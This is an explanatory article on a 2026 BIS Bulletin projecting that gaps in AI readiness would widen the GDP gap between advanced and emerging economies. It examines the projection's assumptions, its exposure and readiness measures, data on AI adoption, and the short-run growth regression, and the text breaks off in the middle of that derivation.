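# The BIS projection that uneven AI readiness will widen the growth gap between rich and emerging economies

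## What the BIS report said, and how to read its main figure

*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) projects that advanced economies would gain more from artificial intelligence (AI) than emerging ones. The difference would be more than 2 percentage points of gross domestic product (GDP) if emerging economies stay as far behind in their readiness to use AI as they are now, and less than 1 point if the readiness gaps halve. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published the paper on 17 February 2026 as Bulletin No 121.

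### Who wrote it, and in whose name

The BIS, in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. It held 380 billion special drawing rights of their currency deposits at the end of March 2026, according to its *Annual Report*. The special drawing right is the unit of account of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The BIS also gives central banks a place to cooperate on monetary and financial stability, and its economists publish research for them.

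The Bulletin is a series of short, fairly technical papers on topical subjects. BIS staff write most of them, sometimes with outside economists, and each paper opens with a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the bank's. No 121 has five pages of text and graphs, plus a short online annex. Its projection is the work of staff and is not an official BIS forecast.

Leonardo Gambacorta heads the bank's Emerging Markets unit, where Enisse Kharroubi is a principal economist. Aaron Mehrotra works in the Monetary Policy unit, and Livia Pancotto, the fourth author, lists an address at the University of Strathclyde. They took most of their cross-country numbers from two other papers. The short-run estimates come from a December 2025 BIS working paper by Gambacorta, Kharroubi, Mehrotra and Tommaso Oliviero of the University of Naples Federico II, who also summarised it in a policy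 brief, *Who benefits from generative AI*. The long-run projection, including the 2-point figure, comes from a model in a paper by Giulio Cornelli, Gambacorta, Dan Rees and Frank Smets. The bulletin lists that paper as a "mimeo", meaning an unpublished manuscript. *Heterogeneity in the effects of AI across countries*, Gambacorta's slides for a Bank of England event on 23 June 2026, still listed it that way.

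The bulletin's conclusions are mostly qualitative. It finds that the gains from AI will vary widely between countries, that advanced economies are better placed in the near term, and that emerging economies differ a great deal among themselves. It argues that better infrastructure, skills and institutions would help countries that are behind catch up. The key takeaways at the start of the paper contain no numbers. The 2-point figure appears once, in the section on long-term effects, just after a warning that any assessment is tentative because nobody knows how fast AI will spread or how large its effects will be.

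### The terms in the claim

Real GDP is the total output of an economy with price changes taken out, so it tracks the volume of production. An industry's value added is its output minus the inputs it buys from others. A bakery that sells bread for $100 and spends $60 on flour and power adds $40 of value. The value added of all industries sums to roughly GDP.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country gets 0.5% more output from the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 0.5%. If TFP rises by 0.5% every year, it will be a little over 5% higher after ten years.

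Economists measure a simulated effect like this one against the path GDP would have taken without the AI productivity gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI left GDP 6% above that path in advanced economies and 4% above it in emerging ones, a difference of 2 percentage points. Emerging economies' GDP would be about 1.9% smaller, relative to that of advanced economies, than it would have been without AI (1.04 divided by 1.06 is 0.981). For differences this small, "2 percentage points" and "2% of relative GDP" are close enough to use interchangeably.

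Convergence is the narrowing of the gap in income per person between poorer and richer countries. It happens when poorer countries grow faster, and it can slow without stopping.

### The claim with its conditions attached

The BIS projects that average real GDP in advanced economies would rise by more than 2 percentage points relative to emerging ones if AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.5% a year for ten years and the gaps in countries' AI readiness stay the same. Readiness means a country's capacity to adopt AI and gain from it, as measured by an IMF index.

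The bulletin sets the gain at 0.5% a year for the United States as a benchmark, according to a note under the graph of the results, although the sentence in the text reads as if every country gained that much. Other countries' gains depend on their industries and their AI readiness, and these differences produce the growth gap.

The number is also an input to the model, so the simulation is not evidence that AI will have an effect of that size. It is an ordinary assumption. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a later BIS Bulletin, found a median of about half a percentage point a year across published estimates of AI's effect on TFP growth. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), writing as head of the IMF, suggested a similar boost to global growth over the next decade, though her figure is for growth in output, not TFP.

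### What the 2 points are

In this projection, AI raises GDP in both rich and emerging economies. The gap widens because GDP rises more in rich economies, and the 2 points are the difference between the two increases. *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 121*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, also reports that value added rises in every industry in the long run, including farming and mining, though workers do move between industries in the model.

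The 2 points are a difference in the level of GDP that builds up over years, though they are also easy to misread as a difference in annual growth. Spread over ten years, they come to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. A growth difference of 2 points every year would leave one group's GDP, relative to the other's, about 22% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

The bulletin invites this mistake. The heading of its results graph describes an "estimated change in the growth rate of real output", yet the vertical axis runs from 0 to 10%. A TFP gain of 0.5% a year cannot add several points to annual growth for years on end. The scale makes sense only as a cumulative rise in the level of output. (The short-run estimates in the same paper, averaging about 0.6 points for advanced economies and 0.45 for emerging ones, do concern growth rates, which doesn't help.)

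The phrase "over a decade" describes how long the productivity gain lasts, but the graph shows output for 80 quarters, or twenty years. Output can keep rising after the productivity gain stops, as firms build up capital to match. Neither the text nor the note under the graph gives the quarter in which the lead of the advanced economies passes 2 points. To find it, a reader has to subtract the mean line for emerging economies from the mean line for advanced ones at quarters 40 and 80. If the lead reaches 2 points by year ten, it grows by 0.2 points a year on average; if it takes until year twenty, it grows by 0.1. The ten-year reading is worse for emerging economies, so it is the safer one to use when asking whether they would still catch up.

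The paper attributes the gap to differences in both readiness and industry mix, which is the share of each industry in a country's value added. Finance, education and information services have the most work that generative AI can help with, and farming, transport and construction have the least. Agriculture makes up a larger share of the economy in emerging countries than in rich ones, and professional services a smaller share. A country could therefore match the United States on every measure of readiness and still gain less because of what it produces. The paper does attribute "a large part" of the differences between countries to readiness. When the BIS promoted the paper in its one-line summary for March, carried in Mondo Visione's *BIS Latest Update* (2026), it said the effect on productivity "depends on preparedness" and did not mention industries.

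### Which countries count as emerging

The sentence with the 2-point figure compares advanced economies with emerging market economies (EMEs). The graph behind it compares 23 advanced economies with a wider group, 47 emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs), and the BIS report switches to that label in the next paragraph, on the half-gap case. Under the BIS's *Convention for country groupings*, EMEs are a subset of major economies within the EMDEs. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report* (2025) listed 29 EMEs. At least 18 of the 47 countries in the simulation must therefore be outside that list, so the headline comparison covers more small developing countries than the word "emerging" suggests.

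Some of the "emerging" economies are rich. That 2025 list included Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong, Israel and Czechia. In January 2026 the BIS adopted the IMF's classification for its statistics and main reports, and moved all five to the advanced group, along with Bulgaria, Chinese Taipei and Macao. Bulletin 121, published a month later, still classed Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong as EMEs. By July, Aldasoro and colleagues were plotting Korea and Singapore alongside the United States and Japan.

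Counting economies such as Hong Kong and Singapore as emerging raises the emerging average in the short-run estimates and makes the gap look smaller. These two show the largest gains of any emerging economies, and Hong Kong ranks second in the whole sample, behind Luxembourg. It is unclear whether the same thing happens in the long-run simulation, because the note under the graph gives the number of countries in each group but doesn't name them. Anyone rebuilding the figure would do well to try both groupings.

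### How much convergence the gap would cost

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth at around 1.5% a year in advanced economies and just above 4% in emerging and developing ones. If growth without AI were 1.5% and 4% a year for ten years, the advanced economy would end up 16% larger and the emerging one 48% larger, so the emerging economy would gain about 27.5% on the advanced one (1.480 divided by 1.161). Reducing the emerging economy's relative GDP by 2% would lower that gain to about 25%.

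Using the IMF's July 2026 forecasts makes little difference. Australian Industry Group (2026) reported growth forecasts of 1.7% for 2026 and 1.8% for 2027 in advanced economies, and the financial news service Newsquawk reported 3.8% and 4.5% in emerging and developing ones. The second row of the table uses the average of each pair. The third row shows a made-up country that grows only slightly faster than advanced economies.

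| Annual growth, emerging vs advanced | Ground gained in ten years | Ground gained after a 2% loss of relative GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4% vs 1.5% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| 4.15% vs 1.75% | 26.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.7% vs 1.5% | 2.0% | about 0% |

In the first case, the loss equals about ten months of catching up. Convergence slows but does not reverse. Gambacorta and colleagues similarly argue in the policy brief on the short-run estimates that many emerging economies would still grow faster than advanced ones, but their incomes per person could converge more slowly.

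The third row is a reason not to rely too heavily on the average. A country that was barely converging would stop, and the projected gap for a badly prepared country could well be larger than the 2-point average. The growth rates are also for total GDP. Where population grows faster than in the rich world, income per person catches up more slowly than the table suggests, so the same 2% amounts to more than ten months of catching up.

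### How the press put it

The specialist press covered the bulletin within days, and its accounts differ mainly in which result they put first. Central Banking's *Emerging economies likely to lag advanced in AI-led growth* opened with the short-term effect and correctly attributed it to BIS economists.

Starr (2026), in *AI boon uneven for emerging markets*, a report for the magazine The Asset, covered the long-run projection in more detail but attributed the warning to the BIS itself. Starr gave the 2-point figure with its assumption of 0.5% a year and called the result "considerable divergence", a strong phrase for roughly 0.2 points of growth a year between groups that are, on average, still converging. The article also left out the comparison in the half-gap case. It said that average GDP in advanced economies "rises by less than 1 percentage point", as if progress in emerging economies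 would take away most of the rich ones' own gain. The original figure is for the lead of advanced economies over emerging ones.

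## Measuring how exposed and how ready each country is

The BIS projection measures exposure by how far the work in each industry overlaps with what AI can do. This measure dates from 2021 and is based on American jobs. For readiness, the projection uses an IMF index with data as of 2023.

### How job abilities become industry scores

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, examined how much the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI can do. They began with ten applications of AI in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had recorded progress since 2010. These were strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognition of instrumental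 music tracks.

The researchers used O*NET to describe jobs. This US Labor Department database describes every occupation by the same 52 abilities, from memorisation and deductive reasoning to stamina. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged how closely each of the ten applications relates to each ability, and the researchers turned their answers into scores from 0 to 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability that scored 0.5 for every application would have an exposure of 5 out of 10.

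An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over its abilities:

$$E_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

Here $A_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$, while $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are O*NET's ratings of the level and importance of that ability in occupation $k$. For chief executives, the ability to understand speech has an importance of 4.5 out of 5, so it gets a large weight. Speed of limb movement gets no weight because its level is zero.

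Dividing by the total of the weights makes a large difference for jobs that need many abilities. Before this step, surgeons had the third-highest exposure of any occupation, just above physicists. After it, physicists fall to 61st and surgeons to 387th, slightly below the average, because so much of surgeons' work is physical. Actuaries and financial examiners are near the top of the final list, and roofers and dancers are near the bottom.

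Exposure in this sense measures only how much AI's capabilities overlap with the work in a job. Felten and colleagues take no position on whether AI will replace the people in an exposed job or make them more productive. The BIS projection has to add the assumption that AI will make them more productive, or at least that the industry will produce more with the same inputs.

To get from occupations to industries, Felten and colleagues averaged the occupation scores in each industry, weighted by American employment in 2019. BIS economists adapted the result to broader sectors in 2024. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, the working paper behind the short-run estimates, then merged 20 sectors into 16 so that they would match the Asian Development Bank's data on value added. They put professional and administrative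 services together, for example, and joined hotels and restaurants with arts and entertainment. (The long-run simulation seems to use a finer list. Its results in the bulletin's online annex cover 18 industries, with administration and arts on their own.)

The 16 scores run from roughly 5.2 to 6.4, with the 10th percentile at 5.695 and the 90th at 6.351. Finance, education and information score highest, followed closely by professional services, health and government. Manufacturing is in the lower half, but above construction, transport and agriculture. Scores of this size are consistent with the original scale of 0 to 10, which Felten and colleagues used before standardising their published scores to an average of zero.

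Felten and colleagues chose their ten applications before ChatGPT existed, and language modelling has no more weight in the total than video games, but the BIS papers describe the scores as exposure to generative AI. The mismatch probably has little effect on the ranking. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 across American occupations between these scores and a later measure designed around large language models. AI can do far more of the work in exposed jobs in 2026 than it could in 2021, but that affects the size of the productivity gain, which the BIS sets separately.

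Robots are a bigger worry because the scores give little weight to physical work. If AI makes industrial robots much more capable, the scores will be too low for manufacturing, which would matter most for economies like China's.

### A weighted average for two economies

A country's overall exposure is the average of its industry scores, weighted by each industry's share of value added. The table shows this calculation for two made-up economies, each with three groups of industries. The highest and lowest scores are the rounded 90th and 10th percentiles from the working paper. The middle score and all the shares are invented.

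| Industry group | Exposure score | Share in economy A | Share in economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, education, information and similar | 6.35 | 40% | 20% |
| Manufacturing, trade and other services | 6.00 | 45% | 45% |
| Farming, construction and transport | 5.70 | 15% | 35% |
| **Weighted average** | | **6.10** | **5.97** |

The average is 0.40 × 6.35 + 0.45 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.70 = 6.095 for economy A and 5.965 for economy B. B's average is only about 2% lower, even though B has half as much of the most exposed work and more than twice as much of the least exposed. If the least exposed group scored 5.2, about the level of farming, the difference would be just under 4%.

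The averages are close because no industry scores near zero, since even roofing calls for some perception and problem-solving. If the scale were reset so that a score of 5.2 became 0 and a score of 6.4 became 1, the same two economies would get 0.75 and 0.64, and B would be 15% behind.

The effect of the exposure score's zero point depends on how a model uses the score. The short-run regression uses only differences between industries, so adding or subtracting a constant does not change its result. A model that multiplies exposure by a readiness score would be very sensitive to the zero point. On the original scale, industry mix would have little effect in such a model, because economy B would be 2% behind on exposure, while the median emerging economy is 24% behind the median advanced one on readiness. The bulletin does not give the formula its long-run model uses to turn exposure into productivity,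 so anyone rebuilding the projection has to choose a zero point and should report how the results change with a different one.

### American scores in other countries

For lack of data, the working paper assumes that the American pattern of exposure across industries holds everywhere. Only a few countries regularly collect information on the tasks people do at work, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But an industry in a poorer country can employ a different mix of occupations, and people with the same job title can do different tasks.

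In the IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) adjust for differences in the jobs people hold in each country. They use International Labour Organization data to count the share of workers in occupations with an above-median Felten score. Drawing on earlier IMF work, they put that share at up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

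Their figures also allow a rough test of the error from applying American scores to other countries. They divide each economy into three broad sectors, and weighting the sectors by their share of GDP gives an exposed share of 66% for the United States. For a group of emerging economies in Asia, Central Asia and the former Soviet Union, without China, it gives 37%. Applying the American sector shares to that group's industry mix instead gives 61%, so most of the difference comes from within the sectors. In farming, mining, manufacturing and transport, for instance, 43% of American workers have exposed occupations, against 18% in the emerging group. The BIS uses 16 industries and separates farming from manufacturing, so its measure should miss less of this difference, but it will still miss some.

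Cerutti and colleagues still assume that an accountant in Vietnam does the same work as one in Ohio. Lewandowski and colleagues dropped that assumption too. They took 18 questions from international surveys of workers, such as how often their job involves email, spreadsheets, presentations or long periods of physical work. They used American workers' answers to estimate how each question relates to the O*NET abilities, then applied those estimates to answers from workers in 53 countries. This gave each worker an exposure score based on the work they reported doing.

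The new scores closely matched the originals in the United States, with a correlation of 0.91 across occupations, but not elsewhere. Average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 of a US standard deviation below the US level when measured with American scores, and 0.8 below when measured with local tasks. Differences in tasks within occupations explain 78% of the variance between countries. These differences are especially large for managers, professionals and technicians, the jobs that raise the scores of finance and information.

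So the BIS method probably overstates how exposed poorer countries are, and in this respect understates the gap between them and rich ones. But combining local exposure scores with the IMF's readiness index would count low computer use against a country twice. In the same study, the share of workers who use computers accounts for 24 to 45% of the differences in exposure between countries, and the readiness index also rises with internet use, broadband and digital skills. Using American scores avoids some of this double counting, largely by accident.

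The local measure also has the least data for poorer countries, where it is most needed. For 12 low- and middle-income countries, the task data come from urban surveys conducted from 2012 to 2014, so Lewandowski and colleagues left farmers out in every country to keep the comparison fair. For another 55 countries without surveys, they predicted exposure from national statistics, including GDP per person, so those countries' scores partly reflect their income.

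Most of these measures miss informal work, meaning work outside registered firms and formal contracts. A single American score for wholesale and retail treats a family stall like a supermarket chain with buyers and analysts. The bulletin says that AI could help very small businesses reach customers, while informal workers face more risk from automation and have less protection, but its exposure scores don't adjust for either. Shares of domestic output also leave out money earned abroad. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) gives the example of Tajikistan, where remittances from Russia equal 37% of GDP. Tajikistan's own jobs have below-average exposure, but its exposure is above average when income that depends on Russian jobs is counted. This added exposure affects household income more than GDP, so it matters for convergence in living standards but is a side issue for the BIS figure.

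### The IMF's readiness index

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores countries from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to each of its four parts. Within each part, IMF staff rescale every indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then average them. If broadband subscriptions ranged from 0 to 50 per 100 people, a country with 20 would get 0.4. The index therefore measures a country's position relative to others, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a country is half ready for AI.

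The working paper reports each part as its contribution to the total, so each part can add at most 0.25. The last two columns show the medians in the BIS's sample of 56 economies.

| Part of the index | What goes into it | AEs | EMDEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet, phone and broadband use, internet cost, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments, online public services | 0.18 | 0.14 |
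| Human capital and labour market policies | Schooling, education spending, digital skills, science graduates, wage flexibility, labour mobility, retraining, social protection | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, patents and papers on frontier technology, bank credit, tariffs and other trade barriers, movement of capital and people | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business, government effectiveness, voice and accountability | 0.20 | 0.14 |
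| **Total** | | **0.71** | **0.54** |

Advanced economies score from 0.58 in Croatia and Greece to 0.78 in Denmark. Emerging economies vary more, from 0.35 in Nepal to 0.80 in Singapore. That range is more than twice the 0.17 gap between the two groups' medians. Singapore has the highest score in the sample and is in the emerging group only because of the old BIS classification. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported scores of 0.77 for the United States, 0.63 for China (31st) and 0.49 for India (72nd).

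The index weights its four parts equally, so its indicators have very unequal weights. The IMF lists ten entries under digital infrastructure but only two under regulation and ethics, the fewest of any part. If entries count equally within each part, the law's adaptability to digital business has five times the weight of fixed broadband. Both regulation entries come from surveys of what people think of their country's laws and government. Across the index, perception surveys supply ten of the 29 entries but carry about 45% of the weight. The two groups are also furthest apart on regulation, which accounts for 0.06 of the 0.17 gap between their median readiness scores, or over a third.

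The gap may still be real. IMF staff say they got equivalent results with a statistical method that derives the weights within each part from the data. But the method note advises against using the index to rank countries, because it includes perception surveys, and recommends using it as a guide to areas for improvement. The BIS projection relies on the scores more heavily than a ranking would, because it uses the size of the differences between them, such as the difference between 0.54 and 0.71, and not just their order. Its optimistic scenario cuts these differences in half.

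The data are another weak point. "As of 2023" means the latest year available for each indicator, so some figures may be older. Since a revision in December 2024, the IMF has withheld a part's score only when it has fewer than a quarter of the indicators, so a score can rest on very little data. Taiwan lost its overall score under this rule, although it is central to the supply of AI chips. Gambacorta and colleagues defend the 2023 data by arguing that structural conditions change slowly. That is reasonable for years of schooling, but less so for the cost of internet access or the skills of people who have since had three years to use chatbots.

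Readiness scores also rise with income, since rich countries have more broadband, credit and research, and better-rated governments. The averages that Cerutti and colleagues use fall from 0.77 for the United States to 0.50 for their two groups of emerging markets and 0.35 for low-income countries. This makes it hard to distinguish readiness for AI from being rich, and a model that scales AI's benefits by the index will give rich countries larger benefits almost by construction. According to the bulletin, countries with higher scores also have more workers in exposed occupations, so readiness and exposure are not independent reasons for a gap.

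The index's most important limitation for a projection is that it doesn't measure how many people or firms use AI. It measures conditions for using AI, including fixed telephone lines and postal reliability, on the argument that good logistics depend on digital technology and skilled workers. Countries with good conditions may not go on to use AI, and since 2025 there has been enough data to check whether they do.

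### Other readiness indices

Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes an index of how ready governments are to design and carry out AI policy. The 2024 edition covers 188 countries and has 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The BIS annex plots it alongside the IMF's AIPI as extra evidence. The United States, Singapore and Korea lead the Oxford index, and several emerging economies are in the top 20. Denmark is close behind Singapore on the AIPI but below Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates on the Oxford index. The annex's average for emerging economies weights countries by GDP, so it mostly reflects large ones such as China and India.

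Capital Economics, a London research firm, publishes an index closer in purpose to the BIS's. The firm assumes that high scorers will generally see the largest productivity gains over the next couple of decades. The February 2026 edition covers 47 countries. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026), the United States came first with 72 points out of 100, followed by Singapore with 59 and the United Kingdom with 55. The Philippines ranked 43rd with 21 points, in the bottom five with Mexico, South Africa, Ukraine and Argentina. Malaysia was 31st, Thailand 37th and Indonesia 41st.

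All three indices put most advanced economies above most emerging ones, and Singapore near the top. They disagree on the size of the gaps and on China. On the IMF's index Singapore is slightly ahead of the United States, and China's score is 82% of the American one. Capital Economics has the United States well clear of Singapore, with China at 69% of the American score. Yet China ranks seventh there and 31st on the IMF's list. (The IMF's list is much longer, but that does not explain it, since at least 30 countries score above China.)

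China ranked 17th on the Capital Economics index in 2024 and rose ten places in two years. The firm attributes the rise to a better outlook for the spread of AI through the Chinese economy, but adds that China's misallocation of resources could keep productivity from rising in proportion. Such a fast rise calls into question the projection's assumption that readiness stays at its 2023 level for a decade, though it may reflect the firm's judgement as much as change in China.

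### Who actually uses AI

The widest data on AI use come from Microsoft and cover 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools from anonymised records of Microsoft product use, adjusted for differences in device access and mobile use.

In the first quarter of 2026 the global figure was 17.8%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, ahead of Singapore with 63.4%, Norway with 48.6%, Ireland with 48.4% and France with 47.8%. The United States was 21st with 31.3%, and Denmark 22nd with 31.2%.

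In early 2026, AI use was 27.5% in what Microsoft calls the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The relative gap barely widened, because use grew by about 20% in the North and 18% in the South, which moved the South's rate from 57% of the North's to 56%. Both measures are correct, but the relative one is more useful for a projection that scales productivity gains by a ratio, and it shows a persistent gap.

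Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates for the second half of 2025, notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that some countries without enough data get a regional average. A person also counts as a user whether they use AI to draft a legal contract or a birthday message, so the estimates measure how widely people have taken up AI but not how much of a country's work they do with it.

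The World Bank's October 2026 blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. The Indian figure excludes informal firms, which would presumably lower it.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT models, also publish national figures on use. Murugan calculated exposure for 141 countries from each country's own mix of occupations and found that it predicts use in both companies' data and in Microsoft's. This gives some support to treating exposure as a driver of adoption, but both exposure and use rise with income. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between their measure of use and GDP. Income could therefore produce the correlation between exposure and use even if exposure did not drive adoption.

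### Where readiness and use disagree

Income makes all these measures agree in broad outline. Among countries at similar levels of readiness, the agreement largely breaks down.

Singapore, Denmark and the United States have almost the same readiness score, between 0.77 and 0.80, but Singapore's rate of AI use is twice that of the other two. Qatar's rate is ten percentage points higher than that of the United States, and Hungary's is slightly higher. The low American rate is odd because the country leads in developing AI and comes first on two of the three readiness indices. One possible explanation is that a smaller share of Americans use AI but do more valuable work with it, though this can't be tested with Microsoft's measure.

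South Africa, by contrast, uses AI more than its readiness would suggest. Capital Economics ranks it in the bottom five, but it was 46th of 147 economies for AI use in early 2026, with a usage rate of 23.1%, according to the local news site IT-Online. Japan, which scores well on the Oxford Insights index, was 48th. Capital Economics accepts that many people may use AI in some low-ranked emerging markets, but doubts that the technology alone can overcome weak governance and inefficient institutions.

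AI use can rise quickly while measured readiness stays the same, as in Korea. The share of people using AI there rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in the next quarter, the largest gain among Microsoft's top 25 countries. Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages for much of the growth in the region, and Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Vietnam all had at least 25% more users in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The IMF's AIPI does not include language. When a foreign developer improves a model's Thai, Thailand becomes readier to use AI without any change in its schools, cables or laws, but its AIPI score stays the same.

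Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes the leading countries, among them the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway, as early investors in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. Those are largely the conditions the AIPI is meant to measure. The index may well cover what a country needs for high AI use and still be a poor predictor of which well-prepared countries will reach it.

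For the BIS projection, the size of the gap between the two groups matters more than any one country's rank. The median emerging economy has 76% of the readiness score of the median advanced one, but AI use in the Global South is only 56% of that in the North. India has 64% of the American readiness score and 53% of the American rate of use among formal firms. These comparisons are imperfect because the groups do not match exactly and the zero point of the AIPI is as arbitrary as that of the exposure scores, but in both of them present use is more unequal than measured readiness. If the projection were rebuilt to scale each country's gain by use, it would start from a wider gap and would need an assumption about how fast the countries behind will catch up.

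## Estimating the short-run effect on growth

The BIS bulletin's short-run figures, 0.6 percentage points of growth for advanced economies and 0.45 for emerging ones, come from a regression on a single year of growth, from 2022 to 2023. In the December 2025 working paper, Gambacorta and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries that were readier for it. But the difference between the two figures reflects industry mix alone, and it is doubtful that AI caused the faster growth.

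### Comparing industries within countries

Countries that are ready for AI differ from the rest in many other ways, so comparing their growth rates directly would reveal little about AI's effect. Gambacorta and colleagues address this problem with a method that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales used in 1998 to study finance. Rajan and Zingales reasoned that if developed financial markets help growth, they should help most in industries that need a lot of outside money, such as pharmaceuticals. So they compared industries within each country, using American data to measure how much outside money each industry needs.

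The BIS version replaces the need for outside money with exposure to AI, and financial development with readiness, measured by the IMF's AIPI. *Estimating Cross-Industry Cross-Country Interaction Models Using Benchmark Industry Characteristics* (Ciccone and Papaioannou, 2022) breaks this kind of estimate into two steps. Here, the first step measures how much faster exposed industries grew than less exposed ones within each country. The second checks whether that difference is larger in countries with higher readiness.

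Suppose finance grew by 4% and construction by 2% in one country, while both grew by 5% in another. The second country grew faster overall, but finance, the industry more exposed to AI, outgrew construction only in the first. If the first country is better prepared for AI, this comparison supports the hypothesis.

A single equation does both steps at once:

$$g_{cj}=\beta\,R_c\,E_j+\gamma\,S_{cj}+\lambda_j+\tau_c+\varepsilon_{cj}$$

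Here $g_{cj}$ is the growth of real value added in industry $j$ of country $c$ from 2022 to 2023. $R_c$ is the country's AIPI score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, $E_j$ is the industry's American exposure score, and $S_{cj}$ is the industry's share of the country's value added in 2022. The industry effect $\lambda_j$ removes growth common to an industry across all countries, the country effect $\tau_c$ removes growth common to all industries in a country, and $\varepsilon_{cj}$ is the residual. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, is positive if exposed industries had a larger growth advantage in readier countries.

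The sample covers 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced. The regressions use 875 of the 896 possible economy-industry pairs. The value-added data come from the Asian Development Bank's input-output tables and are in constant 2010 prices. The regressions weight every pair equally, so mining in Fiji counts as much as finance in the United States.

### What the regression found

The main estimate of $\beta$ is 3.043, with a standard error of 1.394, which makes it significant at the 5% level. To express the result as growth, Gambacorta and colleagues compare an industry at the 90th percentile of exposure, with a score of 6.351, with one at the 10th, with a score of 5.695. They use a coefficient of 2.905, from a version without industry effects:

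$$2.905\times(6.351-5.695)\approx 1.9$$

When a country's readiness is one standard deviation higher, the growth advantage of its highly exposed industry is about 1.9 percentage points larger. With the main estimate of 3.043, the difference is 2.0 percentage points.

The estimate is the difference between two larger numbers, 16.5 points for the less exposed industry and 18.5 for the more exposed one. The paper describes each as an increase in annual growth, but neither is meaningful on its own, because adding 10 to every exposure score would raise both by 29 points and leave the difference unchanged.

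The paper does not report the standard deviation of the AIPI, but we can estimate it from the results. Over the whole sample, one extra point of exposure is associated with 2.519 points more growth. In the version that lets this slope vary with readiness, the slope equals −13.170 + 2.905 × $R_c$. The two slopes are equal when $R_c$ is 5.4, which should be close to the sample average. The medians of the two groups suggest an average AIPI score of about 0.63, and dividing that by 5.4 gives a standard deviation of about 0.12.

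The medians, 0.71 for advanced economies and 0.54 for emerging ones, are then roughly one and a half standard deviations apart. At the advanced median, the fitted equation predicts that the highly exposed industry grows nearly 3 points faster than the less exposed one. At the emerging median, it predicts about the same growth rate for both.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ runs from about 0.25 to 5.8, so the 2-point difference could be as small as 0.2 or as large as 3.8. Adding the combination of exposure and readiness to the regression raises the share of variation it explains from 15.7% to 16.0%. One year of industry growth has many causes, so a small share is normal, but it means a few extreme growth rates could change the result a lot.

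Gambacorta and colleagues also ran the regression with each of the four parts of the AIPI in place of the whole index.

| Measure of readiness | Coefficient | Standard error | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 2.942 | 1.521 | 10% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 2.541 | 1.366 | 10% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 2.525 | 1.451 | 10% |
| Regulation and ethics | 3.079 | 1.283 | 5% |
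| Whole index | 3.043 | 1.394 | 5% |

The coefficients on the parts of the index differ by much less than their standard errors. Countries that score well on one part tend to score well on the others, so each part is partly a proxy for the rest. A government could not use these results to choose between broadband and schools. Regulation gives the clearest result, but that part of the index is based on perception surveys and may reflect the quality of government in general.

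The paper's main robustness check concerns industrial robots, which could also make some industries grow faster than others. Controlling for robots per employee hardly changes the coefficient on exposure and readiness, which becomes 3.140. The control is rough, though. Data on robots exist for only seven of the 16 industries. For countries with gaps in those seven, the authors predicted the number of robots from GDP per person and internet use, both of which are closely related to readiness. For industries with no data anywhere, such as government, they used the lowest figure for any industry in the same country. (The main result also holds if they use zero.)

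### From industries to countries

To get an effect for each country, Gambacorta and colleagues imagine that readiness rises by one standard deviation everywhere. They multiply each industry's exposure by the coefficient from the version with robots, average the results using the industry's share of value added, and subtract the figure for Cambodia, which is the lowest. In symbols, with $\bar E_c$ for a country's weighted average exposure:

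$$\text{effect}_c=3.140\times(\bar E_c-\bar E_{\text{Cambodia}})$$

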